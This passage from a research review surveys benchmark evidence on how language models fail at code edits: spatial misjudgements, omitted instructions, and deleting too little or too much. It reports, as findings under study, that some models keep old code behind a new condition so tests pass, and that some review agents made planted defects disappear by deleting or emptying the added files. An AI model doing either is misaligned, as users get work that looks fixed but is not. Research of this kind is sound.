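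The 15 configurations in the strongest group come from only six models. Five are settings of GPT-6.1-sol and four are settings of Claude Opus 5.5. The six models don't all fail in the same way. At the medium setting, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-astra both passed 67.6% of the edits, but poor geometric foresight accounts for 50% of Claude's failures and only 18% of GPT-6-astra's. GPT-6-astra more often misunderstood the program (42% of its failures) or wrote faulty code (31%). The best configuration, GPT-6.1-sol with extra reasoning, also failed mostly at understanding the program.

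In a rough comparison based on the specific labels, locating errors make up at most 8% of failures, while errors in geometric foresight make up about 31%. The 8% includes the 2.7% of failures in which the model edited code that doesn't produce the part named in the request. It also includes the 5.3% in which the model built a different part, feature or relation from the one requested, which is only sometimes a locating error. The most common geometric mistake is a part that collides with its neighbours, disappears inside them or leaves a gap (9.2%), followed by unexpected effects of a changed parameter (7.3%) and parts that float or come loose (5.3%). The spatial total excludes another 5.8% of failures, in which a later transform turns or stretches the edit, as with the tilted rail, because the study counts those as misunderstandings of the program.

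In vTikZ, by contrast, the two kinds of error were about equally common. Newer models are probably one reason for the difference, but the files differ too. About half of the Blender programs were rebuilt from other designs by AI agents, which were told to keep the code readable and the parts separate. A model can find a chair leg far more easily in such a program than in a list of unnamed paths.

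*VEDIT-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on videos made by code, also suggests that models find it harder to handle the consequences of a change than to make the change itself. It gives separate scores for direct changes, which the instruction asks for, and derived changes, which follow from the direct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 both scored 96.3 out of 100 on direct changes, but Claude scored 90.9 and Kimi 83.8 on derived changes. Derived changes need not be spatial, so this is only indirect evidence about how well models predict where a change will put a component.

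### Pointing at the target

When a programmer highlights code before asking for a change, the model no longer has to search the whole file. Comparing results with and without the highlight should therefore show how much of the difficulty lies in finding the target. Chi and colleagues made this comparison with seven models in EDIT-Bench, and included a third version that also gave the position of the user's cursor.

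| Model | Code only | With highlight | With highlight and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Average | 55.8% | 56.5% | 55.1% |

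Highlighted code raised the average score by only 0.7 points, though Chi and colleagues call it crucial to performance because it helped five of the seven models. The benchmark's 540 problems are 108 requests, each in five languages, so the average gain is worth less than one request. Adding the cursor lowered GLM-4.6's score by almost 12 points but made little difference on average to the other models.

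The effect may be small because the request often identifies the target anyway. Some users pasted in an error message, for example, and others referred to a comment in the code. Models can also fail after finding the right place. Chi and colleagues found faulty indentation and missed edge cases among GPT-5's failures. The tests record only whether the finished code works, so they can't show how many failed edits were in the wrong place.

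*SAFEdit* describes the three versions as a test of spatial grounding. They test whether a model can use a position in a file, which is a different skill from predicting a position in a picture. A model could use every highlight correctly and still move the butterfly's wing in the wrong direction.

*How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) more strictly separates finding where to edit from writing the edit. It studies models that can fill in several parts of a text at once instead of writing from beginning to end. In one condition, the model receives the exact number, positions and boundaries of the required edits and only has to write their content. Other conditions remove some positions, add false ones or shift the boundaries, which shows how sensitive the result is to each kind of locating error.

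The highlighting results may not apply to current models, because none of the 44 entries on the EDIT-Bench leaderboard in January 2026 was a 2026 model. Claude Sonnet 4 was first with 64.8%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 59.8%. The first version of the study reports 540 problems and one model above 60%, while the 2026 conference version reports 545 problems and three models above 60%.

### Showing the model a picture

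Few studies have directly tested whether a picture of the drawing helps models edit its code, though it should if models make spatial errors because they can't see what the code draws. In vTikZ, GPT-4o made only one more successful edit with a picture of the original drawing than without one. Nishina and Matsui included seven models that can process images but gave them only code. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched the structure of a target drawing better when it had a picture of the target, but the task was to draw the target from scratch, and someone who asks for an edit usually has no picture of the finished result.

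*3DCodeEdit* has the most informative test, in which models could revise their first edit up to eight times with different kinds of help. Some reread their own code, and some also saw pictures of the object they had built. Others received comments from a separate reviewer model that had seen the pictures. The reviewer listed the requirements the object failed and, in some cases, also described how it differed from the request.

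| Model | First attempt | Rereads code | Sees pictures | Told what failed | Told what failed and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6% | 68.3% | 74.0% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 64.7% | 71.5% | 76.0% | 75.6% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 36.9% | 42.6% | 49.7% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.0% | 31.4% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 50.3% |
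| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.9% | 10.9% | 12.5% | 14.4% | 16.7% |

Pictures helped every model, but by at most 7.1 points over rereading the code. The two strongest models rarely acted on what they saw. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.5 revisions after looking at its own results and 2.7 after receiving a reviewer's full comments.

Poor image recognition doesn't explain this, because Claude Opus 5.5 reached 83.3% when it reviewed its own edits in a separate conversation, about the same as with the other reviewer. As the reviewer, it had to write a checklist, examine the pictures for each requirement and look for reasons to fail the edit. In one such review, GPT-6-luna noticed that the rockers it had added to a chair ran from side to side instead of front to back, and then corrected them. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it reviewed its own edits, reaching 37.2%, against 50.3% with GPT-6-luna as the reviewer.

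Pictures are useful for detecting spatial errors. As a judge, GPT-6.1-sol agreed with human labels 93.8% of the time when it saw pictures and 84.3% when it saw only the code. When judges already had the pictures, adding the code made almost no difference.

The study also concludes that feedback helps more than extra reasoning, which is true of GPT-6.1-sol but not of Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1-sol reached 74.7% on a first attempt at its best reasoning setting, compared with 85.6% with a reviewer. With extra reasoning, Sonnet passed 73.7% of the edits on its first attempt without seeing any pictures, compared with 71.2% for medium reasoning and a reviewer, but it produced more than three times as much text. The share of all its edits that failed on geometry fell from about 23% to 11%, so Sonnet can work out much of the geometry from the code alone if it reasons for longer.

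## Leaving out part of the instruction

A model can find the right component and identify its shape correctly but still leave out another change in the same request, such as moving the Cocoa card on the shop page.

### Failures that resemble omissions

A model that renames a function but not the calls to it has made the change the instruction names and missed others that follow from it. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026) calls this a failure of revision propagation. Ordinary software can often find the missed changes. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits via Interleaving Neural-based Induction and Tool-based Deduction* (2026) reports that 53.6% of commits (sets of changes saved together in a project's history) contain linked edits, such as renames, that a code editor's standard tools can detect. Those tools can't find a request the model left out, because it appears only in the instruction.

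A model can be good at making the changes an instruction states and poor at updating the other parts that depend on them. In chart-editing tests by Tang and colleagues, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, met 89.5% of the explicit requirements on one benchmark after training on editing examples, but made only 73.1% of the coupled updates. These updates are hardest when the dependent text doesn't repeat the edited value. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) asked models to change a fact in a scientific manuscript, such as the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. The models nearly always corrected sentences that gave the number. The best of five systems corrected 70.5% of the claims that only implied it, such as "a few hundred items", and the worst corrected 14.8%.

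A model can also attempt every change and get some of them wrong. One drawing in Vector-Bench shows a railway station with a dark signal, a misplaced train door and a sagging cable. Claude Sonnet 5 fixed the signal, but it moved the door 24 units past its proper place and bent the cable further from its correct shape. Gupta and Hebbar count one repair out of three, although the model attempted all three.

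A length limit can cut off the output before the model reaches a change. The truncated file is usually unusable, and nobody can tell whether the model would have made the remaining changes.

### Why long requests fail so often

If a model makes each of *k* changes successfully with probability *p*, and the changes succeed or fail independently, the probability that it makes all of them is

$$P(\text{all } k) = p^k.$$

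With five changes and a 90% chance for each, this is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| Success per change | 3 changes | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 86% |

To complete 90% of five-change requests, a model would need to get each change right about 98% of the time.

The probabilities of making each change correctly multiply, so one or two hard changes can account for most of the failures. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on six code style rules, each tested alone. The model followed four of them at least 99% of the time, but followed the rule on line length only 86.8% of the time and the rule on variable name length 79.4% of the time. Multiplying all six rates gives 68%.

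The chart results show that longer requests are harder to complete in full. The trained Qwen model met 89.5% of the requirements on one benchmark and 89.6% on another. But it met every requirement in 84.6% of tasks on the first and only 27.7% on the second, which supplies most of the study's longest requests.

If a model's mistakes aren't independent, its success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of its files and gets each change right 80% of the time on the other half. It still gets 90% of changes right on average, but it completes 66% of five-change requests instead of the predicted 59%, because its mistakes cluster in the same files. Mistakes also cluster when one change depends on another. If a user asks for a chart and then for labels on its bars, a model that fails to insert the chart can't add the labels either. But each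 added instruction may also make a model less reliable on all the rest, and the success rate then falls faster than the formula predicts.

### Circuit edits, from one change to fifteen

*NetlistBench* (August 2026) tests whether models leave out part of an instruction, using requests of different lengths. Its 2,342 tasks on circuit files comprise 800 questions and 1,542 edits. To grade an edit, software converts the model's file and the correct file into lists of components, connections and settings. The edit fails if the lists differ, apart from harmless variations such as `1k` for `1000`.

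The table gives pass rates for flat circuits, which have no nested subcircuits. The first column of figures is the average pass rate across six kinds of single edit, such as removing a component or changing its value.

| Model | Single edits | 3 edits | 6 edits | 9 edits | 12 edits | 15 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 80% | 57% | 56% | 41% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 58% | 51% | 39% | 34% |
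| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 70% | 33% | 21% | 17% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 44% | 18% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 78% | 34% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 72% | 28% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 91% | 74% | 63% | 50% | 33% | 31% |

The averages don't show how widely success varied by kind of edit. Every model removed components correctly at least 97% of the time, but success at adding one ranged from 41% to 83% without reasoning.

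Claude's fall from 80% to 26% is mostly because longer requests contain more edits that can go wrong. A model that gets each edit right 91.4% of the time would complete 26% of fifteen-edit requests. The same calculation for the shorter requests puts Claude's success per edit between 91% and 94% at every length, and GPT-4.1's between 89% and 93%. Neither model's success per edit clearly declines as the list grows, while DeepSeek's without reasoning falls from 76% with three edits to 68% with twelve.

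These rates are only a guide to how often models omit edits, because the edits in each request depend on one another and a task also fails if the model damages another part of the circuit. The study lists omitted edits among the failures, along with edits made twice, changes to parts the request didn't mention and terminals rewired to the wrong point. It gives no count for each type, so the share due to omission is unknown.

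Pass rates were much higher when the models reasoned before answering. On a subset of 718 tasks, built-in reasoning raised DeepSeek's pass rate from 52% to 81% and Qwen3.6-Flash's from 45% to 85%. Asking the models to write out their reasoning step by step, without the built-in mode, raised DeepSeek's rate to 75% and Qwen's to 78%. On requests with fifteen edits, built-in reasoning raised DeepSeek's pass rate from 0% to 18% and Qwen's from 0% to 54%.

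Rewriting the circuits in PySpice, a notation based on the Python programming language, helped less. DeepSeek's overall pass rate rose to 58%, while Qwen's stayed at 45%. On three-edit requests for circuits with nested subcircuits, both models' pass rates fell from about a third to 10%. Results for each kind of task in this subset are rough because each has at most 30 cases. DeepSeek passed 13% of the three-edit requests in the subset but 44% in the full benchmark.

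### Does each added instruction make the others harder?

Research on following many instructions mostly concerns writing new text or code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on programming problems with up to five extra rules, such as a maximum line length or a format for comments, and checked each rule with a program. The table shows how often seven leading models followed every rule on everyday programming tasks. The last column is the one-rule score raised to the fifth power, which is the expected score for five rules if following one rule did not affect the chance of following the others.

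| Model | 1 rule | 3 rules | 5 rules | 5 rules, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 88.8% | 64.2% | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 57.1% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.9% | 52.3% | 35.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 54.0% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 48.2% | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 85.0% | 53.7% | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.7% | 43.7% | 25.7% | 36.3% |

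All seven models did worse than they would have if following one rule had no effect on following the others, so the rules seem to have interfered with one another. But on competition problems with the same kinds of rules, all seven did better than this assumption predicts. GPT-5, for example, followed all five rules in 41.0% of cases, against a prediction of 37.5%. Failures may have clustered in the same problems. In both sets, most of the decline is what we would expect from multiplying the success rates for the individual rules.

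*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used a task closer to editing. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, received a meaningless text and a list of rules, each telling it to replace one word with another. The rules were equally simple and unrelated, so any decline had to come from the load. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. This model therefore followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, but at lengths well beyond a typical edit request.

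Kutomanov also reviews an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given 500 words, the best model included only 68%, and most of the errors were omissions. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models in that experiment stayed reliable up to a certain number of required words and then declined more sharply.

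The best evidence for ordinary office files comes from *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agent systems on 546 single edits to Microsoft Word documents and 96 combinations of edits.

| System | Single edits | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3.8-27B | 50.4% | 31.2% |
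| Three people, average | 85.2% | 69.4% |

Claude Code's small drop is surprising, because if each edit independently had an 87.5% chance of success, even a two-edit request would succeed only 77% of the time. Its failures may be concentrated in a few kinds of edit. The combined tasks may also use easier commands, since they come from 27 scenarios while the single edits cover 231 commands. The people's score fell by almost 16 points, so combining edits is harder for people too.

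### Vector-Bench and its length limit

Scores on Gupta and Hebbar's benchmark, published in July 2026, are among the lowest of any editing test. Each instruction describes the damage to a drawing as a person would see it, without object names, coordinates or colour codes, and requires three to nine repairs. The last row of the table gives the outputs that passed.

| Result | Outputs | Share of 1,360 |
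|---|---|---|
| At least one repair made | 679 | 49.9% |
| Every repair made | 44 | 3.24% |
| Every repair made, rest unchanged, file valid | 32 | 2.35% |

Most failures therefore came before preservation mattered. Only 12 outputs made every repair and then failed for another reason.

The output limit, between 4,096 and 7,002 tokens depending on the input, left the models little room. In one successful task, Claude Sonnet 5 used 3,521 of the 4,243 tokens allowed. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the limit on all 40 tasks and scored zero, probably because its reasoning used up the available tokens. GPT-5 hit it on 85% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score, 15.0%, even though the limit cut off 40% of its outputs. Of its 25 valid files, 6 (24%) passed, though the tasks that produced valid files may have been easier.

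The limit doesn't explain every incomplete output. Nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder, never hit it and had no technical errors. Of their 360 outputs, 12 (3.3%) made every repair and 6 passed. Most of these models are small or cheap, so the results don't show how well the strongest models would do with a higher limit.

Strict scoring doesn't explain the low scores either. When Gupta and Hebbar allowed repairs to be 50% further from the correct drawing, the number of outputs with every repair rose only from 44 to 67, so most unfinished drawings were not near misses. But the score counts a repair as missing whether the model ignored it or badly misjudged it, so the 3.24% figure can't be used to measure omission.

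### Missing features on web pages

WebCompass (Lei and colleagues, April 2026) looked more directly at what was missing. A judge model scored each edited web page against a checklist, and a model then classified the reason for every lost point. Each new component in the editing tasks has several parts. A shopping cart, for instance, needs quantity controls, a running total and a way to save its contents.

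Entirely missing features made up 40% of the editing errors by Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models tested, and incomplete features made up another 30%. Missing features alone accounted for up to 76% of the errors by Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Lei and colleagues call this failure partial implementation and conclude that models often lose track of complex instructions. Errors of layout and appearance were the second most common type.

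In repair tasks, by contrast, the most common error was leaving a defect unfixed. This made up 49% of the errors for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at repair, and 74% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking. Newly introduced defects made up 8% to 12% of errors for the commercial models. An unfixed defect isn't necessarily an omitted instruction, though, because the model had to find the defects itself. The prompt gave the number of defects and listed eleven possible types.

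Some of the missing features in the editing tasks may not be omissions either. The models wrote their changes as search-and-replace blocks, and the software discarded any block it couldn't apply, so a feature could be missing even though the model had written the code for it. The model may also have been unable to build the feature, and the error counts don't separate inability from forgetting.

*3DCodeEdit* found far fewer omissions. Changes that the model never attempted made up only 4.1% of failures, while edits that other code undid or distorted made up 8.5%. The paper labels only the earliest fault in each failure, but this can't be hiding many omissions, because a skipped instruction belongs to the first stage. The lower share is more likely due to the paper's shorter requests, which usually change one or two parts of an object, and its newer models. Reux and colleagues also found that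 partly edited features were less common in their drawings than changes to the wrong feature.

Reasoning didn't reduce omissions in WebCompass, though it may have in the circuit tests. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 22.2 out of 100 for carrying out edits in the right places, compared with 27.7 for the ordinary version. It also left out more features when writing new pages. Lei and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning separates the list of requirements from the code that should meet them, but they didn't test this. These models were also weak editors, so reasoning had little skill to build on.

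### Splitting a request into steps

Asking for one change at a time helps if the model makes a single change more reliably than one of five requested together, or if someone checks each step. Otherwise, by the formula above, five steps that each succeed 90% of the time still all succeed only 59% of the time. Suppose a check catches every failed step, and the model gets one more try with the same 90% chance. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and all five succeed 95% of the time. Checking only the finished file and repeating the whole request once would give 83%.

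Zhong and colleagues found that revealing the rules one by one, rather than all at once, raised the share of answers that followed every rule by about 3 to 4.5 percentage points on average for everyday tasks and by about 8 for competition problems. The effect varied by model. On everyday tasks with five rules, GPT-5 rose from 34.4% to 48.5%, but Claude 4 Opus fell from 46.8% to 42.1%.

The extra rounds also broke more code. With five rules on everyday tasks, the share of solutions that passed their functional tests fell by 9.3% relative to the original prompt when models received the rules one by one, compared with 5.8% when they received them together. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting an edit, because models that received all the rules at once wrote a new program, while those that received them one by one wrote a program first and then edited it.

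Reordering the instructions is less promising. Zhong and colleagues found that models followed the first rule best when they received all the rules at once, and the last rule best when they received them one at a time. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position across models.

More steps can also lead to more mistakes. In tests on code for mobile apps, *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) found that models of two sizes did better when they wrote the whole file at once than when they made a series of edits, since each edit was another chance to change the wrong passage. Planning first can make results worse too. Kruthof reports that when Claude Opus wrote a short plan before revising a manuscript, it corrected 55.5% of the claims that only implied the changed fact, compared with 70.5% without a plan. Systems such as *SAFEdit* assign planning to a separate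 agent.

Checks need to cover each requested change, because an overall judgment often misses an omission. While building their training data, Tang and colleagues had a model judge whether each chart edit had been applied, then had a second model check the requested operations one at a time. In 34.6% of the requests with several changes, the first model had approved an edit that lacked at least one of them. Models may also struggle to notice a single omission. *AbsenceBench* (2025) asks models to identify what has been removed from a text, and they did worse when less was missing, especially with poems and number sequences.

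The list also has to include earlier requests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) followed coding agents as users added new requirements. The agents met the newest requirement on the first try in 77.3% of cases, but sometimes left earlier ones unfinished. After a failed check and a report of what was wrong, they satisfied every requirement within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. In 20.9% of the cases where they fixed a particular requirement, another was still unmet.

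## Deleting too much and deleting too little

Users who ask a model to remove something usually name it without saying where it begins and ends, so the model has to work out the boundaries from the code. The function below adds up the prices in a shopping basket, takes 10% off for long-standing customers, and then takes £5 off any total above £50.

```python
def total(cart, user):
    price = sum(item.price for item in cart)
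    if user.is_legacy:
        price = price * 0.9
    if price > 50:
        price = price - 5
    return price
```

The request is "remove the legacy discount". The correct edit deletes the line `if user.is_legacy:` and the line below it. Deletion avoidance means keeping code that the intended edit requires removing. Here, a model switches the discount off but leaves it in the file:

```python
def total(cart, user, legacy_discount=False):
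    price = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    if legacy_discount and user.is_legacy:
        price = price * 0.9
    if price > 50:
        price = price - 5
    return price
```

In this over-deletion, the legacy discount has gone, but so has the other one:

```python
def total(cart, user):
    price = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    return price
```

Suppose a test checks that a long-standing customer with a £40 basket pays £40. The correct version passes, and so do both faulty ones.

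### Deletions missing from successful repairs

Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for deletion avoidance in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the project's code, and its repair succeeds if it passes the task's tests. In 377 of the tasks, the developer who fixed the bug removed at least one line of non-test code without putting it back in the same function or class.

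The team compared the developers' repairs with those of five models on the public leaderboard, which were submitted between July and November 2025 and ran in the same agent software. They used only the 197 tasks that all five models solved and the 57 that all five failed. A model got credit for a deletion only if the developers had removed the same line from the same place.

| Model | Recall, solved tasks | Precision, solved tasks | Recall, failed tasks | Precision, failed tasks |
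|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 74.3% | 30.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 69.3% | 29.9% | 35.6% |
| Salesforce SAGE | 68.0% | 66.2% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.5% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 34.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% |

Even when their repairs passed, the models made an average of only 65.2% to 71.7% of the developer's deletions per task. But the median was 100% for every model, so each one removed everything the developer had removed in at least half of the tasks it solved.

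Precision would be 100% if the models had deleted only lines that the developers also deleted. On the solved tasks it was about as low as recall, so the models also removed many lines that the developers had kept. Some of the gap between the models' deletions and the developers' may therefore come from different but valid repairs. On the failed tasks, recall was clearly lower than precision, which fits better with the models avoiding deletions.

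On the solved tasks, the models edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4% of the required deletions and the right function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, but removed the exact line for only 44.6% to 51.6%. These percentages count every line equally, whereas the table averages over tasks. The exact-line figures are lower than the recall in the table, which suggests that the models missed a larger share of the deletions when the developer had deleted a lot.

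### Old code behind a new condition

To find out what the models wrote instead, Ebrahimi and colleagues had another model, MiniMax-M2.7, classify 2,358 repairs, including those for tasks that only some of the models solved. About half removed or replaced most of the code that the developer had removed, and 85.2% of these passed the tests. Another 29.0% kept the old code and added a condition or bypass around it, which the team calls Guard-and-Go. Of these, 72.2% passed. The rest tried to fix the problem elsewhere, and 39.6% of them passed. Guard-and-Go also made up 29.0% of the 1,703 passing repairs.

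The team identified ten forms of Guard-and-Go. In about 40% of the repairs they could assign to a form, the model added a condition that caught the case in the bug report and left the old code running for every other input. This was the most common form. In another 17%, the model made an exception for one kind of input. In 8%, it caught the error that the old code raised and returned a default value.

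Adding a new condition can be a sound repair if the old code was right for all other inputs, but the next programmer has to work out whether both paths are still needed. Guard-and-Go repairs that passed were larger than the developer's in 61.1% of cases, though this varied greatly by model, with 97.8% for GLM-4.6 and 33.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus's repair was smaller than the developer's in 45% of its cases, so keeping old code doesn't always bloat a program.

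### Adding tests for removal

When tests pass even though the old code is still there, it is usually because none of them checks for it. Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote new tests that fail if a particular piece of old code remains in the file. They began with tasks in which deletions made up at least a quarter of the developer's changes, and chose the most important deletion in each, such as a removed condition or a whole block. They excluded 24 tasks in which an existing test already covered that deletion and five for which they couldn't write a reliable check, which left 34.

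Four newer models then attempted all 34 repairs. Of the 136 attempts, 86 (63.2%) passed the original tests, and 57 (41.9%) also passed the new tests. Adding the new tests reduced the number of successful repairs from 21 to 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.8, from 26 to 18 for GLM-5.2, and from 18 to 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. About a third of the repairs that passed the original tests therefore still contained the code that the developer had removed.

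That proportion doesn't apply to SWE-bench Verified as a whole, because the team chose tasks with many deletions and left out those whose existing tests already covered the main deletion. The new tests also compare source text without running the program, so they fail any repair that keeps the old lines, even if the program works correctly. The models had no instruction in the bug report to remove those lines.

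### When deletion is the whole task

Ebrahimi and colleagues' next benchmark, CanItDelete, avoids this problem by asking only for removals. The team searched the histories of 200 popular Python and JavaScript projects and found 79,074 single-file edits that only deleted lines. They ranked these edits by file length, number of lines deleted and number of separate places changed, and kept the top 200. In the median task, the model gets an eight-word request and must delete 34 lines from four places in a file of about 1,550 lines.

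The model receives the whole file, and a program checks its output without a judge model. All the target code must be gone, and everything else must work as before. The model may change spacing or ordinary comments, but commenting out the target code doesn't count as deleting it. If a line appears several times, the model must delete the right copy.

Failures fall into two groups. In the first, incomplete deletion, some target code remains. The model may have removed only part of it, left it in place and added something, or cut in the wrong place. In the second, the model removed the target code but damaged something else, usually by deleting too much. The table gives approximate task counts, calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

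| Model | Correct | Target code left | Too much deleted | Other damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158 | 27 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 148 | 20 | 29 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 134 | 37 | 26 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 134 | 36 | 25 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 133 | 30 | 32 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 130 | 53 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 124 | 49 | 24 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95 | 67 | 35 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 92 | 73 | 31 | 4 |
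| GPT-4.1 | 72 | 114 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50 | 109 | 37 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 36 | 150 | 14 | 0 |

Success rates ranged from 18% to 79%. Incomplete deletion was the more common type of failure for all but two of the twelve models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2.

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that, across twelve models, about a quarter of failures involved leaving the code in place and adding something, about a quarter involved removing only part of the target, and slightly more involved deleting too much. They call the first kind dominant and equate it with Guard-and-Go, but it was the most common kind for only three of the models. Many of the incomplete deletions therefore look more like the omissions in long requests than like Guard-and-Go.

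The team also concludes that some models exchange one error for the other as they improve. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while over-deletions rose from 13 to 29. But the benchmark records an over-deletion only when the model has removed all the target code, which GPT-4.1 did in 86 outputs and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 180. The two models therefore cut too much in about the same share of their completed deletions, 15% for GPT-4.1 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

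### Four levels of help

To learn why models fail, the team gave five of them increasing amounts of help, each level adding to the one before:

- **Request only:** the short request and the file.
- **Explicit deletion:** an instruction to remove the code completely, without conditions, comments, replacement code or other workarounds.
- **Region:** the names of the functions or areas that contain the target code.
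- **Exact lines:** the precise text to delete, with an instruction to preserve everything else.

The first four columns of figures show success rates. The last two show the remaining failures when the model had the exact lines.

| Model | Request only | Explicit deletion | Region | Exact lines | Target code left | Other damage, including over-deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
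| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% | 17.5% | 26.0% |

The figures for Claude cover 173 tasks, because technical failures at the provider cost it the rest.

Forbidding workarounds changed success by at most 2.5 points in either direction, so the models had probably understood that the user wanted a deletion. Naming the region helped a little more, and the largest gain over the previous level was 9.5 points, for GLM-5.2. Giving the exact lines was the only change that helped every model. It almost eliminated Claude Opus 4.8's failures, so that model's main difficulty had been working out which lines to delete.

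When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the exact lines to delete, it left target code behind in 3.0% of tasks, down from 10.0%. But it still deleted past the boundary, added code or did other damage in 16.5% of tasks, about the same as the 16.0% without the exact lines. Lack of information can't explain these errors, because the model had both the boundaries and an instruction to preserve everything else.

Some failures at the first level may reflect unclear boundaries rather than poor editing. In the shopping example, nothing in the function uses `user` after the discount is removed. One programmer would delete it too, while another would keep it because other files still pass it in. Keeping `user` is therefore an incomplete deletion if the reference comes from the first programmer's commit, and removing it is an over-deletion if the reference comes from the second's. A model and one of the researchers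 checked that each request covered every deletion and that its boundaries could be determined from the file, but the study includes no scores from programmers on the same tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the requests, which might have favoured it, although it came second and gained the least from the exact lines. The popular projects in the benchmark may appear in the models' training data, which would make the scores too high. The team picked the hardest deletions, so the best model's failure rate of one in five is a poor guide to everyday deletions.

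### Over-deletion in other tests

Few studies count over-deletion separately. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to implement 212 small bug fixes and new features from eight C projects. They inspected every result by hand and found that GPT-4o had deleted unrelated code in 9 cases, Ministral3 in 6 and Qwen3-Coder in 5. In one of these cases, GPT-4o was asked to add support for an escaped backslash to a program that reads text patterns, but it also removed the code for three other special characters, which broke the program.

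These counts, 2% to 4% of the commits, are probably too low, because each result has only one label and another fault can hide an over-deletion. When GPT-4o tried to fix an incorrect index, for example, it removed three unrelated variables, but it also used a name that didn't exist, so the code could not compile. The models are also old or small. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two ran on a laptop.

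Recent agents sometimes delete whole files. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 proposed changes that each added a small feature to an open-source project. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on printing messages from certain parts of the program. Three agents reviewed each change five times, with instructions to fix any problems it introduced. In some runs, the defect disappeared only because the agent deleted or emptied a file that the change had added, or undid a renaming that was itself the feature.

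| Model | Agent alone | Told where the defects are | Also warned about deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

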